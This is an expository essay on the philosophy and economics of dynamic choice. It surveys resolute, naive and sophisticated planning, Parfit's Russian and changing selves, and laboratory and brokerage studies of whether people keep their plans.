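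On some accounts of resoluteness, the plan avoids the conflict by changing what the agent prefers. Once the professor has resolved to refuse, she no longer wants the assistant post. Gustafsson replies that if the professor has to give up her preferences to escape the dean, this supports the claim that they were irrational. Changing her preferences is also an extra option at the start, so it needs its own branch in the tree, and it may have drawbacks. If they were serious enough, she would pay the dean instead.

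Critics can add that a resolve of this kind is a change of taste rather than resoluteness. The change would help the viewer, since she would no longer want the second episode. But if she still wants it despite her resolve, the theory gives her no reason to resist. In more recent work, Bratman moves closer to this account. He suggests that when rationality requires someone to keep to a plan against her current preferences, she may be under rational pressure to change them.

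Another account holds that adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people can usually still break their plans. If they could remove their own later options, doing so would be precommitment. This is a strong objection to the view that resoluteness makes giving in impossible, but a weaker one to the view that a strong-willed person only chooses not to give in.

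A person might also care about keeping to her plans. Kavka allows that someone who took pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself could win the million. She would have a reason to drink, and even a sophisticated chooser with her preferences would drink. Some writers describe this concern as a second-order preference that leaves her ordinary preferences unchanged. Gustafsson answers that if it matters to her choice, it already belongs among her overall preferences.

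He also thinks it irrational to care about a plan merely because one has adopted it. The reasons for adopting it may no longer apply, and having decided adds nothing to them. He thinks a special aversion to paying for what one could have kept for free is irrational too. He admits that these judgements go beyond formal decision theory, which places no limits on what people may care about. They are also open to dispute, because many people want to be able to rely on themselves, and it isn't obvious why that desire is less reasonable than the professor's desire for a grander title.

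The mildest form of resoluteness requires an agent to follow her plan only as long as she doesn't prefer to depart from it. It can still make a difference when neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better than the other. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain, and he may reasonably turn back at its foot. But turning back there is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. Bratman's planner avoids this outcome because he keeps to a plan unless something is wrong with it.

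Gustafsson rejects even this requirement in a money pump with the same structure, and his reasoning also applies to Abraham. Abraham objected to a plan of setting out and turning back because staying at home would be better. At the foot of the mountain he can no longer stay at home, so the objection no longer gives him a reason to go on. This reasoning makes it hard to find anything irrational in his last choice, but it doesn't explain how he should have avoided a result worse than another he could have had.

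### Whether success proves a procedure rational

In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek accepts that resolute agents sometimes do better but denies that this proves resoluteness rational. He points out that in the toxin case the agent is rewarded for how she deliberates as well as for what she does. He compares this with a belief that is useful to hold. Someone living in Russia under Stalin might have been safer if she had believed everything the Communist Party said. Her safety would have been a good reason to want the belief, but not evidence that it was true.

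Gauthier had denied that actions are like beliefs in this respect. He held that a person can recognise that a badly supported belief would make her life go better, but that she can't recognise this of an action and also think that the procedures aimed at success count against it.

Verbeek replies that Gauthier has compared the wrong things, because success is to action what truth is to belief. A person can't recognise that a belief is true and also think that the procedures aimed at truth count against it, so belief and action are alike in this respect. Good ways of forming beliefs sometimes lead to false ones, and lucky guesses are sometimes true. Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a way of choosing to be rational. He requires only that the agent be justified in believing that it will succeed.

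David Velleman goes further and argues that choosing a procedure by its success begs the question, because that choice would itself have to follow some procedure. Verbeek hesitates to agree because he thinks the charge works only against someone who already regards accepting a procedure as a matter of finding out the truth, and McClennen and Gauthier don't.

Verbeek's conclusion also affects the other side's money-pump arguments, which treat a sure loss as a sign of irrationality. Defenders of these arguments can accept half of his conclusion, denying that a procedure must be rational because it brings a gain but still holding that one which guarantees a loss must be faulty. But they must then explain why the million that the sophisticated chooser misses isn't the relevant kind of loss. They could say that nobody takes anything from her, whereas the dean takes the professor's money.

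Verbeek thinks the right way to choose depends on the details of the case. He recommends resoluteness to people who minimise regret, like the stallholder who turned down the umbrellas, because he thinks their own standard requires them to keep counting options they gave up. He tells the potential addict to abstain, because stopping after the first dose would take more willpower than the man is likely to have.

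### When to reconsider

A resolute agent needs a rule for when to reconsider a plan, since nobody should carry one out regardless of what happens. New information is the clearest reason to reconsider. But when the toxin drinker sees the money in her account, she learns only what her plan already allowed for.

Suppose she unexpectedly learns at noon that the illness will make her miss an important meeting, so drinking will cost her the equivalent of $600,000 rather than $5,000. Under Gauthier's test, she should still drink, because she would come out $400,000 ahead, and without the plan she would have gained nothing. Only a cost above $1 million would release her. This rule is demanding, since she would be giving up $600,000 that she could keep by not drinking. A more lenient rule might release her whenever she received bad news, but then she would have a motive to look for it.

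She could include exceptions in her plan, as the potential addict did in his commitment, but only for possibilities she foresees. For the rest, she could follow Bratman's advice to keep to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. But she would then have to judge for herself what counts as a problem, perhaps when she badly wants a reason to abandon the plan.

Strong feelings don't settle the question either. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* cites Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who makes a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her later preference may be a better guide to what she cares about than her plan was, and she would have to refuse the epidural if she ignored every preference she formed under pressure. But if a strong desire always released people from their plans, the viewer could watch her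 second episode.

### When utilities stay the same

McClennen and Gauthier's case is strongest when the agent values the outcomes the same way throughout. The farmer who promises to return his neighbour's help wants the same things before and after he receives it. The toxin drinker would accept a day's illness for a million dollars both at midnight and in the afternoon. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* notes that constant preferences like the farmer's provide a fixed standard for comparing ways of deliberating. By that standard, the farmer does better as someone who keeps his promises. It is still disputed whether this makes it rational for him to keep the promise once he has had the help.

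The player with common-ratio preferences also values money the same way throughout, and being resolute is less demanding for her. If Thoma is right that someone who cares only about outcomes may either take the $3,000 or gamble, the player can use her plan to decide between two permissible options. She then needn't claim that the plan makes an irrational choice rational. But if certainty is itself one of her ends, she has to give up something she wants at that moment to carry out the plan.

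### When utilities have changed

The viewer has no fixed standard, because her ranking of the outcomes changes after the first episode. At the start, the best way of deliberating is one that makes her stop after one episode, but by her ranking while she is tempted, the best way is one that lets her watch two. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* argues that Gauthier's defence therefore fails in cases of temptation. The defence was supposed to protect her resolution from her changed preferences, but which way of deliberating is best now depends on those preferences.

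In 1997, Gauthier responded to the problem of temptation by pointing out that a tempted person usually keeps her preferences about similar choices in the distant future. Even when the viewer is about to watch a second episode, she wants to watch only one at tomorrow's break. By her present preferences, always resisting is much better than always giving in. But the 2017 paper replies that she would like even more to give in today and resist on every other day. Taking good means to her ends does not require her to treat today like tomorrow.

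McClennen looks for a reason to keep to the plan in the benefits that the viewer's earlier and later selves share. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* describes him as holding that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolution when resolute choice is best for both. The viewer's later self prefers one episode to none, but she has already watched the first episode when she decides about the second, so stopping won't bring her that benefit.

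The comparison with cooperation also becomes strained. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* points out that if the viewer's selves were separate people, the later self would never have agreed to the plan. She would be like a farmer who returns from a rest to find that his neighbour has harvested the other half of his field without being asked. Returning the favour might be kind, but if he cares nothing for kindness or custom, he gains nothing by it. If she is one person throughout, she has changed her mind. Suppose a farmer has promised to help with his neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own, but the neighbour has come to dislike him and now wants to work alone. It would be absurd to force the help on the neighbour, and the viewer's earlier preference seems to have no better claim to be satisfied once she has dropped it.

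She may still have other reasons to stop. If she gives in today, she may find it harder to trust her resolutions tomorrow. But that is a consequence of what she does now, so a sophisticated chooser would take it into account without giving up separability. She will also regret the second episode, which gives her a reason to stop if she now cares about how she will feel later. McClennen's theory goes beyond these reasons only if the plan itself gives her a reason to stop even when they are absent.

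Her preferences may also misrepresent what she wants. She may care about her work as much as ever and be only briefly confused by the temptation. In that case she should stop because stopping serves her real desires, and this would be a reason to stop even if she had never made a plan. The paper therefore concludes that Gauthier's and McClennen's arguments are unnecessary when the underlying desires are stable and fail when those desires really change.

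It allows one exception. Her lasting desires for work and entertainment may leave it open whether one episode or two would be better, while both permissible rankings place one episode above none. If she is going to switch from one ranking to the other during the break, she will foresee this and watch nothing, which is worse than one episode on either ranking. She can avoid this by keeping to a single ranking. In this case the plan settles something her desires leave open, since they permit her to follow it but don't require her to.

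None of this helps when a person no longer wants what the plan was for at all. Verbeek borrows Gauthier's example of Mark, a boy who finds girls repulsive but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark expects to change in the same way, and he could resolve now to avoid girls for good. Verbeek thinks he should let his preferences change, without making that resolution or enrolling in an all-male military school to protect himself. Once they change, having planned to avoid girls will give him no reason to do so.

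## Whose utilities should count when values change

Mark has little at stake, so he can let his preferences change and see what he wants then. Other people care deeply about what they will do after their values change, and precommitment gives them some control over it. Both precommitment and resolute choice favour the earlier utilities. If the potential addict binds himself to stop after one dose, he does better by his earlier utilities but worse by his later ones. Few people would side with the addict against his former self, but it is harder to justify giving priority to the earlier utilities when the later self has thought it over and still disagrees.

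### The Russian and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He says that his ideals are essential to him, so if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for the land is "his corrupted later self". In middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document.

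The Russian, the potential addict and the dieter who avoids restaurants that serve cake have different reasons to restrict their later options. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, the dieter's ranking never changes, so a menu without cake suits her at every moment. The addict's ranking does change, but there is an obvious reason to distrust the later one. Parfit gives the similar example of a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can refuse him because addiction clouds judgement, and Odysseus's crew can ignore his orders for much the same reason. The Russian is no longer a socialist in middle age, but he is calm and well informed, and nothing need be clouding his judgement.

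According to Parfit, most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from any promise they made to him. He compares this to the case of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. By this standard, the wife should let her husband have his land.

Parfit thinks she can refuse only if she believes that the man asking isn't, in some sense, the man she made the promise to. On his theory, a person's identity over time consists in psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, that vary in strength. When they weaken enough, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife may feel that the young man she married has gone and that nobody can now release her, just as nobody can release someone who promised a friend,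 now dead, to look after his children.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit applies this idea to only one side of the arrangement. If the older man is a different self, the young man has signed away someone else's inheritance, and Parfit finds some force in the claim that a person can commit only his present self. The wife has also lived through the intervening years, about twenty by Beck's estimate, and may no longer be the self who made the promise. If a change of self is like a death, she might even be the young man's widow, with no power to revoke anything. Finally, the husband has lost his socialism but presumably not all his memories, projects and other traits. His wife made her promise to the whole man, so he should keep some of his right to release her.

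Parfit could answer that his example is partly about what the wife feels. She loves the young man, and her wish to be loyal to him is easy to understand even if it is unclear how many selves there are. But her loyalty gives the older man no reason to want the peasants to have his land.

### Going by present values

One simple rule is that people should choose by the values they have at the time. Strotz thought it rational for a man to abandon yesterday's plan, because today he is "a different person with a new discount function", and also to try to make tomorrow's self do what he wants today. On this view, the young Russian may sign the document and the older one may try to escape it. If the document holds, the earlier values win because the earlier self acted first, not because they are better.

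The rule can look foolish when a later self has to live with the result. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. He would love the rides today but probably won't at ninety. Erik can still turn the offer down by his present values if he now wants his ninety-year-old self to enjoy himself.

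This answer doesn't settle the Russian's case, because he wants the peasants to have the land whether or not his older self approves. Pettigrew's Fernando faces a milder version of the same conflict. If he makes a binding decision now, his pension scheme will give a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires. He would like to do this, but he knows that after retiring he will prefer to give the money to his children.

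Parfit argues that people can rationally care less about their distant future because they are less closely connected to it. Even great imprudence therefore need not be irrational, but he thinks it is morally wrong. A boy who takes up smoking, for example, may hardly care that it could give him a painful death fifty years later. Parfit compares the boy's future self to future generations, who have no vote and can't defend themselves, and holds that we should treat our future selves no worse than we may treat other people.

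This principle counts against the Russian's document, since it is usually wrong to give away another adult's inheritance without his consent. The young man might reply that the peasants have a better claim to the land than he ever will. That may be a good argument, but it is about justice and would be equally good if the estate were going to his brother.

### Going by the values of the self who isn't tempted

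A second proposal is to side with whichever self is free of temptation. Strotz suggested a practical version, in which he would trust a person to decide how much to save and spend for the rest of his life, as long as the plan started a couple of years later. Such a person is as good a judge as anyone of how to divide his money between 1960 and 1970. Strotz worried about choices that bring immediate pleasure but do harm later.

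The proposal works well for the addict and for people with present bias. It doesn't help with the Russian, because neither his younger nor his older self is giving in to an immediate pleasure. At both twenty-five and forty-five, he can decide calmly what should happen to the land many years later.

Each self can also accuse the other of poor judgement. The young man calls the older one corrupt, and the older one can call him naive. Sometimes one of them knows more. If the older man has found out that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, he has learned something that a complete plan would have allowed for. If they agree about the facts and differ only in what they value, neither can claim to be better informed.

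Whether the person will approve of a choice afterwards is a poor test of it, because the choice can change the values behind that approval. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, and at present she would much rather wait. But if she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and value having that child above any other she could have had. Her later approval is no reason to conceive now. Pettigrew discusses the same worry in a paper on nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes people's values, they may approve of the nudge later only because of that change.

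Regret can fail as a test too. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise until the book falls short of them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had. Bratman's advice to avoid choices one will regret gives her no guidance, because she will regret either choice.

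### Weighing all the selves together

Pettigrew treats a person as a corporate entity made up of selves with different values. His own solution is for the person to choose by a weighted average of the utilities of all their past, present and future selves. In a project description published by the University of Bristol, he compares this with combining many climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels.

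Suppose the potential addict gives weight *w* to the utilities he will have after trying the drug and 1 − *w* to those he has before. Trying and stopping is worth 7 by his earlier utilities and 4 by his later ones, so it scores 7(1 − *w*) + 4*w* = 7 − 3*w*. Trying and continuing is worth 0 by the earlier utilities and 6 by the later ones, so it scores 0(1 − *w*) + 6*w* = 6*w*. Continuing therefore scores higher than stopping only when the later utilities get more than 7/9 of the weight, or about 0.78.

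Abstaining is harder to score because the man's choice determines which later self will exist. If he abstains, he never acquires the addict's utilities. Suppose his tastes then stay the same, so abstaining is worth 5 to him at both times.

| Weight on later utilities | Try and stop | Abstain | Try and continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4.75 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 5 | 5.4 |

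On these figures he should try the drug and stop if *w* is below 2/3, abstain if it is between 2/3 and 5/6, and become an addict if it is above 5/6.

If he gives both sets of utilities equal weight, he will also carry out his plan. At the second node stopping still scores 5.5 and continuing 3, so he stops, as the resolute chooser does, but not because he made a plan. Weighing secures dynamic consistency only if the weights stay fixed while the utilities change. If addiction makes him care more about his present tastes after he takes the drug, and *w* rises to 0.9, he continues.

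Weights that are both reasonable and fixed are hard to find. Parfit's idea that people may care less about selves to whom they are less connected suggests one way to set them. But the young Russian and the man he becomes at forty-five are only weakly connected. If each discounts the other's values accordingly, each gives his own the most weight, and they still disagree about the land.

It is also hard to decide how much weight past values should have. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has lost all interest in it and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, some friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If her old ambition has enough weight, she should join the band even though she no longer wants to play in one. Giving abandoned values no weight would avoid this result, but it would also mean ignoring the young Russian's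 ideals once he has lost them.

### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

The threshold of 7/9 also depends on treating one unit of utility before the drug as equal to one unit after it, an equality that the man's choices can't establish. Multiplying his later utilities by ten gives 60 for continuing and 40 for stopping, which represent the same preferences. But with these numbers, trying and stopping scores 7 + 33*w* and continuing scores 60*w*, so continuing scores higher once *w* exceeds 7/27, or about 0.26.

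Strotz illustrated this problem with a family of brothers. Each brother cares about his own satisfaction and, to different degrees, about that of the others. Each year the oldest divides the income from an estate, then dies, and the next oldest takes over. The current head knows that his successor will have other favourites, so he can set up an irrevocable trust or give his own favourites extra now. Judging which division would be best for the family as a whole would require comparing one brother's satisfaction with another's. Strotz thought that a single person over time raises the same problem, because he is "an infinity of individuals". He concluded that it makes no sense to tell economists to respect the consumer's wishes when those wishes differ from one date to the next.

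One response is to use a rule to put all the selves' utilities on a common scale. Pettigrew considers a Zero-One Rule, which in its usual form gives each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. If the rule is applied just to stopping and continuing, they score 1 − *w* and *w* respectively, so continuing wins whenever *w* is above one half. The rule is simple, but it treats the two selves' stakes as equal by definition, even if one faces ruin and the other only mild disappointment.

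A person may have better evidence about his own selves than about other people. Suppose that before trying the drug, the man would put up with seven days of toothache to make sure he later stopped taking it, and that afterwards he would put up with two days to be allowed to continue. If toothache is equally bad for him at both times, the original numbers are on a common scale and the threshold of 7/9 is meaningful. But he has to assume that the drug hasn't changed how much he minds toothache, and it might well have.

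### Treating other selves like other people

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden denies that rationality requires a person to coordinate with his earlier and later selves. He holds that the attitudes someone ought to have at a time never depend directly on the attitudes he has at other times. He also holds that, in working out what to think now, a person should treat his beliefs about his own past and future attitudes the same way as his beliefs about other people's attitudes.

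Hedden's first argument uses puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. Hedden thinks we can tell what each duplicate ought to believe from that duplicate's present evidence, without settling the dispute. His second argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state, so the past matters only through its effects on that state, such as memories.

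Hedden's article is about belief, but the same approach extends to choice. The older Russian need not give his former ideals any more weight than a stranger's, unless he now cares about them. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to deny that rationality requires dynamic consistency. The young Russian may still bind his older self if that serves his present ends, but he then needs the same kind of moral justification as he would for binding another person.

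This approach may excuse too much. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, begins with someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap it back. She ends up with the same banana and ten cents less, which looks foolish. But if she preferred what she was getting each time, it is hard to say when she went wrong.

Doody looks for an explanation in two game shows. In the first, a contestant knows which of two boxes contains a skiing holiday and which contains a beach holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in either box and then chooses which box to take. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher there, which makes sense as long as she thinks she will more likely than not still prefer it when she chooses. Then she changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. In the second show, she prefers a ranch holiday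 to a cruise but doesn't know which box contains which. Everyone knows that a die roll decided this, with a five-in-six chance of the ranch being in the second box. She puts the voucher in that box, learns that the ranch is in the first, and takes the first box without the voucher.

Both contestants lose $50, but only the first seems irrational. Doody explains that the first could have hidden her mistake by taking the beach holiday, while everyone could see that the second had lost a bet. People depend on cooperation, so they want to seem reliable to others and to themselves, and Doody thinks they have come to value a flattering and believable story about their lives for its own sake. Someone who spoils that story for a slightly better holiday fails to get what she wants at that moment. A defender of a view like Hedden's can criticize her for this without any rule about choices over time.

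If the explanation is right, people should also be more forgiving about important choices. In Doody's example, taken from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student leaves his sick mother to fight the Nazis, completes his training and then goes home to her. It would have been better to stay with her all along, but he hardly seems irrational. A great deal depended on his decision, months had passed, and the choice was partly about what sort of person to be. Doody thinks that someone whose deepest values have changed, such as Parfit's Russian, has little reason to fit his actions into his old self's story. So the older Russian's concern for his story gives him little reason to let the peasants have the land.

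Doody's account depends on a speculative history of how people came to care about their stories. It also doesn't imply that everyone who seems foolish is irrational. A creature with no interest in its own story could trade the banana back and forth without doing anything irrational. Doody suspects that people misjudge this creature because they can't help treating it as one of themselves. Anyone who is sure the creature is making a mistake has a reason to reject Hedden's view.

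Others have looked for rational requirements that apply over time rather than at a single moment. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that rational requirements can govern processes such as reasoning, which take time. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, grants that there may be such requirements but thinks they derive from more basic ones about single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one requirement that spans time, the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Even if that is right, it doesn't oblige the older Russian to carry out a plan whose purpose he has rejected.

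### Paying to sign and paying to cancel

A trader can make money from people whose values change. Suppose the young Russian doesn't involve his wife but pays a lawyer 100 roubles for a document that will give the land to the peasants. In middle age, before it takes effect, he pays the lawyer another 100 roubles to cancel it. He keeps the land, as he would have if he had signed nothing, but he is 200 roubles poorer. Doing nothing would have been better by both his socialist values and his later ones, since the peasants get no land either way.

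If he could have foreseen at the start that he would cancel the document, his mistake was in planning, since he could have worked out by backward induction that his first 100 roubles would achieve nothing. If he had good reason to think that his ideals would last, his decision was reasonable even though it turned out badly. Likewise, someone whose taste in fruit changes every few minutes should expect to want her banana back, so she should not pay nickels to trade it.

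Foresight doesn't protect him from every loss. Suppose he already has a document that gives the land away, and he can cancel it for free at any time. He predicts that he will cancel it in middle age. The lawyer offers to make it irrevocable for 100 roubles, and he accepts. The peasants get the land, and he is 100 roubles poorer than if he had kept the original document and never cancelled it. Both his selves would have preferred the same result without the fee. But at twenty-five he couldn't get that result, because his older self would have wanted the land back and cancelled the document.

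This time his planning isn't at fault, because he correctly predicted what he would do and bought what he wanted at a price he was willing to pay. It is also hard to blame the change in his values. Unlike the professor with cyclic preferences, whose ranking is circular at every moment, the Russian has an orderly ranking at each age. If a father had paid 100 roubles to stop his son from undoing a bequest, nobody would call either of them irrational, although they too could have saved the fee by cooperating.

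Defenders of resolute choice would say that the older man should cooperate, but the plan fails McClennen's condition that both selves must gain from it. Giving weight to both selves' utilities would protect him if he used the same weights at both ages, since he would then judge the document the same way each time. If each self gives itself extra weight, the lawyer can still exploit him. Pettigrew accepts this and denies that being exploitable makes a person irrational.

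According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inconsistency over time may be unavoidable for someone who changes so much that he has no lasting concerns. The Russian hasn't changed that much. He would rather have the 200 roubles at both ages, so at either age he can fault himself for paying the lawyer twice when he could have foreseen it. That shared preference doesn't settle what he should do with the land, because no decision about it would satisfy him at both ages.

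## What people do in multi-stage decisions: the experiments

The Russian's change of mind takes about twenty years, which is too long for a laboratory experiment. Most experiments on broken plans use gambles like the common-ratio tree instead of trying to change people's tastes. In these gambles, a person can prefer one option before a draw and another after it, and researchers study what people do about that conflict.

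A subject's first move often reveals too little to tell whether he is naive or resolute. Both types start on the plan that looks best and differ only at a later choice node, which a subject may never reach if a chance event comes first. Hey and Lotito explain why asking subjects what they plan to do works badly. Subjects who needn't carry out the plan have no incentive to report it honestly, and the question may prompt them to plan when they otherwise wouldn't have. If the experimenter makes them carry it out, they have precommitted, and the experiment can't show what they would have done when free to choose.

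### Bids as evidence of a plan

Hey and Lotito also asked people how much they would pay to play. Fifty students at the University of York worked through three sets of four decision trees. In the short tree of the first set, a random draw gives a player a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 and an 80% chance of £50. In the long tree, she first chooses between playing the short tree and taking a ticket that pays £31 with a 25% chance and £1 otherwise. The other two trees offer the same prospects as single choices, which shows how she ranks them when she has no later decision to make.

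The ticket always pays £1 more than the plan of entering the draw and taking the £30. A player who turns down the ticket and then takes the £30 therefore ends up with £1 less than the ticket would have paid.

Suppose she gives a probability *p* the weight √*p*/(√*p* + √(1 − *p*))², a special case of one of the formulas Hey and Lotito fitted. She values a gamble at its lower payment plus the difference between the two payments multiplied by the weight for the probability of the higher one. After the draw, an 80% chance of £50 is worth 0.497 × £50 = £24.85 to her, so she prefers the £30. Before the draw, planning to gamble gives her a 20% chance of £50, worth £12.42, while planning to take the £30 is worth £8.04. The ticket is worth £9.04.

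| | Bid for the short tree | Choice after the draw | Bid for the long tree | Choices in the long tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | £12.42 | £30 | £12.42 | Enters the draw, takes the £30 |
| Resolute | £12.42 | Gamble | £12.42 | Enters the draw, gambles |
| Sophisticated | £8.04 | £30 | £9.04 | Takes the ticket |

In the short tree, the naive and sophisticated players both take the £30, but the naive player bids £4.38 more because she expects to gamble.

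The students bid in groups of five and had 15 minutes for each set, including any practice. Everyone then played all twelve trees, and a ball drawn from a bag determined which tree was used for the auction. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid out of a £20 participation fee and received whatever she had won in that tree. Because the winner's own bid does not set the price, bidding one's true value is normally the best policy. Hey and Lotito fixed the draws so that they could observe the later choices, and they admit in a footnote that this deceived the students.

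The bids and choices gave them 24 noisy observations per student. They say people who answer the same question twice typically give different answers 25% to 35% of the time. If each answer has the same independent chance of being a mistake, 30% disagreement implies that about 18% of answers are mistakes. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers the £30 both before and after the draw would then show the common-ratio pattern by mistake about 15% of the time. A naive player would gamble by mistake after about 18% of draws and look resolute in those cases.

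For this reason Hey and Lotito classified each student by their answers taken together rather than by a single choice. They fitted a naive, a resolute and a sophisticated model to the answers, allowing for errors, and picked the one that made the answers most likely. The naive model fitted best for 25 students, the resolute one for 20 and the sophisticated one for 5. For 28 students the evidence against expected utility was strong, and of these 15 were classified as naive, 12 as resolute and 1 as sophisticated. The classifications of the other 22 are less informative, because the three models make the same predictions for anyone who maximises expected utility.

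Some of the classifications are weak. For one student, a version of the model gives a 63% probability of being naive, 31% of being sophisticated and 6% of being resolute, assuming all three types were equally likely beforehand. But strikingly few students were classified as sophisticated, though economists who study present bias often assume that people are. Hey and Lotito also hadn't expected so many resolute students. They suspect that the compulsory 15 minutes gave students time to work out a strategy and see the benefit of keeping to it.

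### Dividing forty euros

Hey and Panaccione dropped the auction and had 71 subjects in Rome divide €40 in two stages. The amounts reveal more than a choice between two options would. In one problem, the first option has a 60% chance of being selected. Within it, the money then goes on two further options with chances of 70% and 30%, while the second option splits 60% to 40%. For a moderately cautious person who overweights small probabilities, Hey and Panaccione calculate these divisions:

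| | Placed on the first option | Then placed on its 70% branch |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €11.04 |
| Naive | €27.25 | €15.05 |
| Resolute | €27.25 | €20.88 |
| Sophisticated | €21.10 | €11.65 |

Naive and resolute subjects again start alike, then differ by nearly €6 at the second stage. Myopic and sophisticated subjects differ by about €1 at most, which is hard to detect in a single problem because subjects could only divide the money in whole euros. Each subject therefore faced 27 such problems with different probabilities, and one problem counted for payment.

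The resolute model fitted best for 39 of the 71 subjects (55%), the sophisticated for 16, the naive for 9 and the myopic for 7. Only 36 subjects had a type that fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level, but 61% of those were resolute. The version published two years later, *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?* (2011), also finds a resolute majority. In the York experiment, by contrast, half the students looked naive.

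Before the experiment, Hey and Panaccione tested their method on simulated subjects whose type they knew. For one plausible set of preferences, it correctly classified all the naive and resolute subjects and about 97% of the sophisticated ones. It misclassified 17% of the myopic subjects as naive and 12% as resolute. Errors at that rate couldn't make most subjects appear resolute if few of them were.

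But the simulations assume that every subject is one of the four types, and a fifth type of person could look resolute. In the example, the resolute subject places 77% of his remaining money on the more likely branch, and the naive one places 55%. Someone who misjudges probabilities when he faces four possible payments, but judges them well when only two are left, would also strongly favour the more likely branch at the second stage. He would do so because he preferred it at that point, not because he was keeping to an earlier plan.

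Later studies examine ambiguity, where subjects don't know the probabilities. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, ran a similar two-stage division with a paid and an unpaid group. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* also sorts its subjects into resolute, naive and sophisticated types, and for more than half of them it rejects the hypothesis that they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Under ambiguity, a person may therefore abandon a plan because she has drawn the wrong conclusion from the first event.

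### The same gamble before and after the draw

Participants in the York and Rome experiments each answered many problems, knowing that only one would count. We can read their answers as real preferences only if we assume that they treated each problem as if it stood alone. That assumption is itself a principle about choice in stages, and people who violate independence might not follow it.

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) designed a real-money experiment that does not rely on any such principle. They gave different groups different versions of one common-ratio problem. Some people committed to a choice before an initial random draw, some chose after getting through it, and others chose between the equivalent one-shot gambles. Comparing the groups tests each principle without asking anyone the same question twice.

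The results contradict what Cubitt and colleagues call timing independence, the principle that people should make the same choice whether they fix it before the draw or make it afterwards. An expected-utility maximiser satisfies it. So do a resolute chooser and Machina's player, who gamble either way. Naive and sophisticated choosers with common-ratio preferences violate it, because they would commit to gambling before the draw but take the money if they chose after it. The comparison can't distinguish naive from sophisticated choosers, because people who choose after the draw have nothing to decide beforehand.

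Separability has done better. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) gave three groups different histories before a decision and found no evidence that the history affected their choices. They call this a harsh test of the principle. The result counts against Machina's claim that risks people have escaped still influence their choices, at least for most people. A comparison of groups could still miss a minority who are influenced this way, and it can't show how any one person would have chosen with a different history.

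Some people choose differently across versions because they don't multiply the probabilities along the tree, not because they change their minds. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested the same people on several versions and found that the level of the probabilities plays an important part in whether they treat a two-stage lottery as equal to the single-stage lottery with the same prizes and overall probabilities.

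### Where traders mean to stop

The largest body of evidence comes from people who had to record their plans in advance. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2023; journal version 2025), Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues studied about 190,000 customers of an online brokerage. Customers must set a loss limit and a gain limit whenever they open a position, and the brokerage sells if the position reaches either one. They can change both limits later or sell by hand, and the records show every change.

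Most traders planned to get out after a small loss and hold on for a larger gain. But after losses they moved the loss limit further down, and after gains they sold before reaching the gain limit. By the time they closed their positions, the gain limit was smaller than the loss limit in the vast majority of cases.

A trader may have good reasons for this. News about the company can justify a new limit, and some customers may enter a high gain limit only because the form requires a number. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 2,621 participants. Participants could accept or reject a gamble with equal chances of winning or losing the same amount, and could stop whenever they liked. Because they knew the odds, they could learn nothing about the next round from earlier wins and losses.

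One group got a single gamble and another got a long series. A third group faced the same series, but first had to set a loss limit and a gain limit that they couldn't change. Over 80% of these plans allowed a larger gain than loss, and only 7% did the reverse. The average gain limit was more than three times the average loss limit. Participants who played the series without limits were more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

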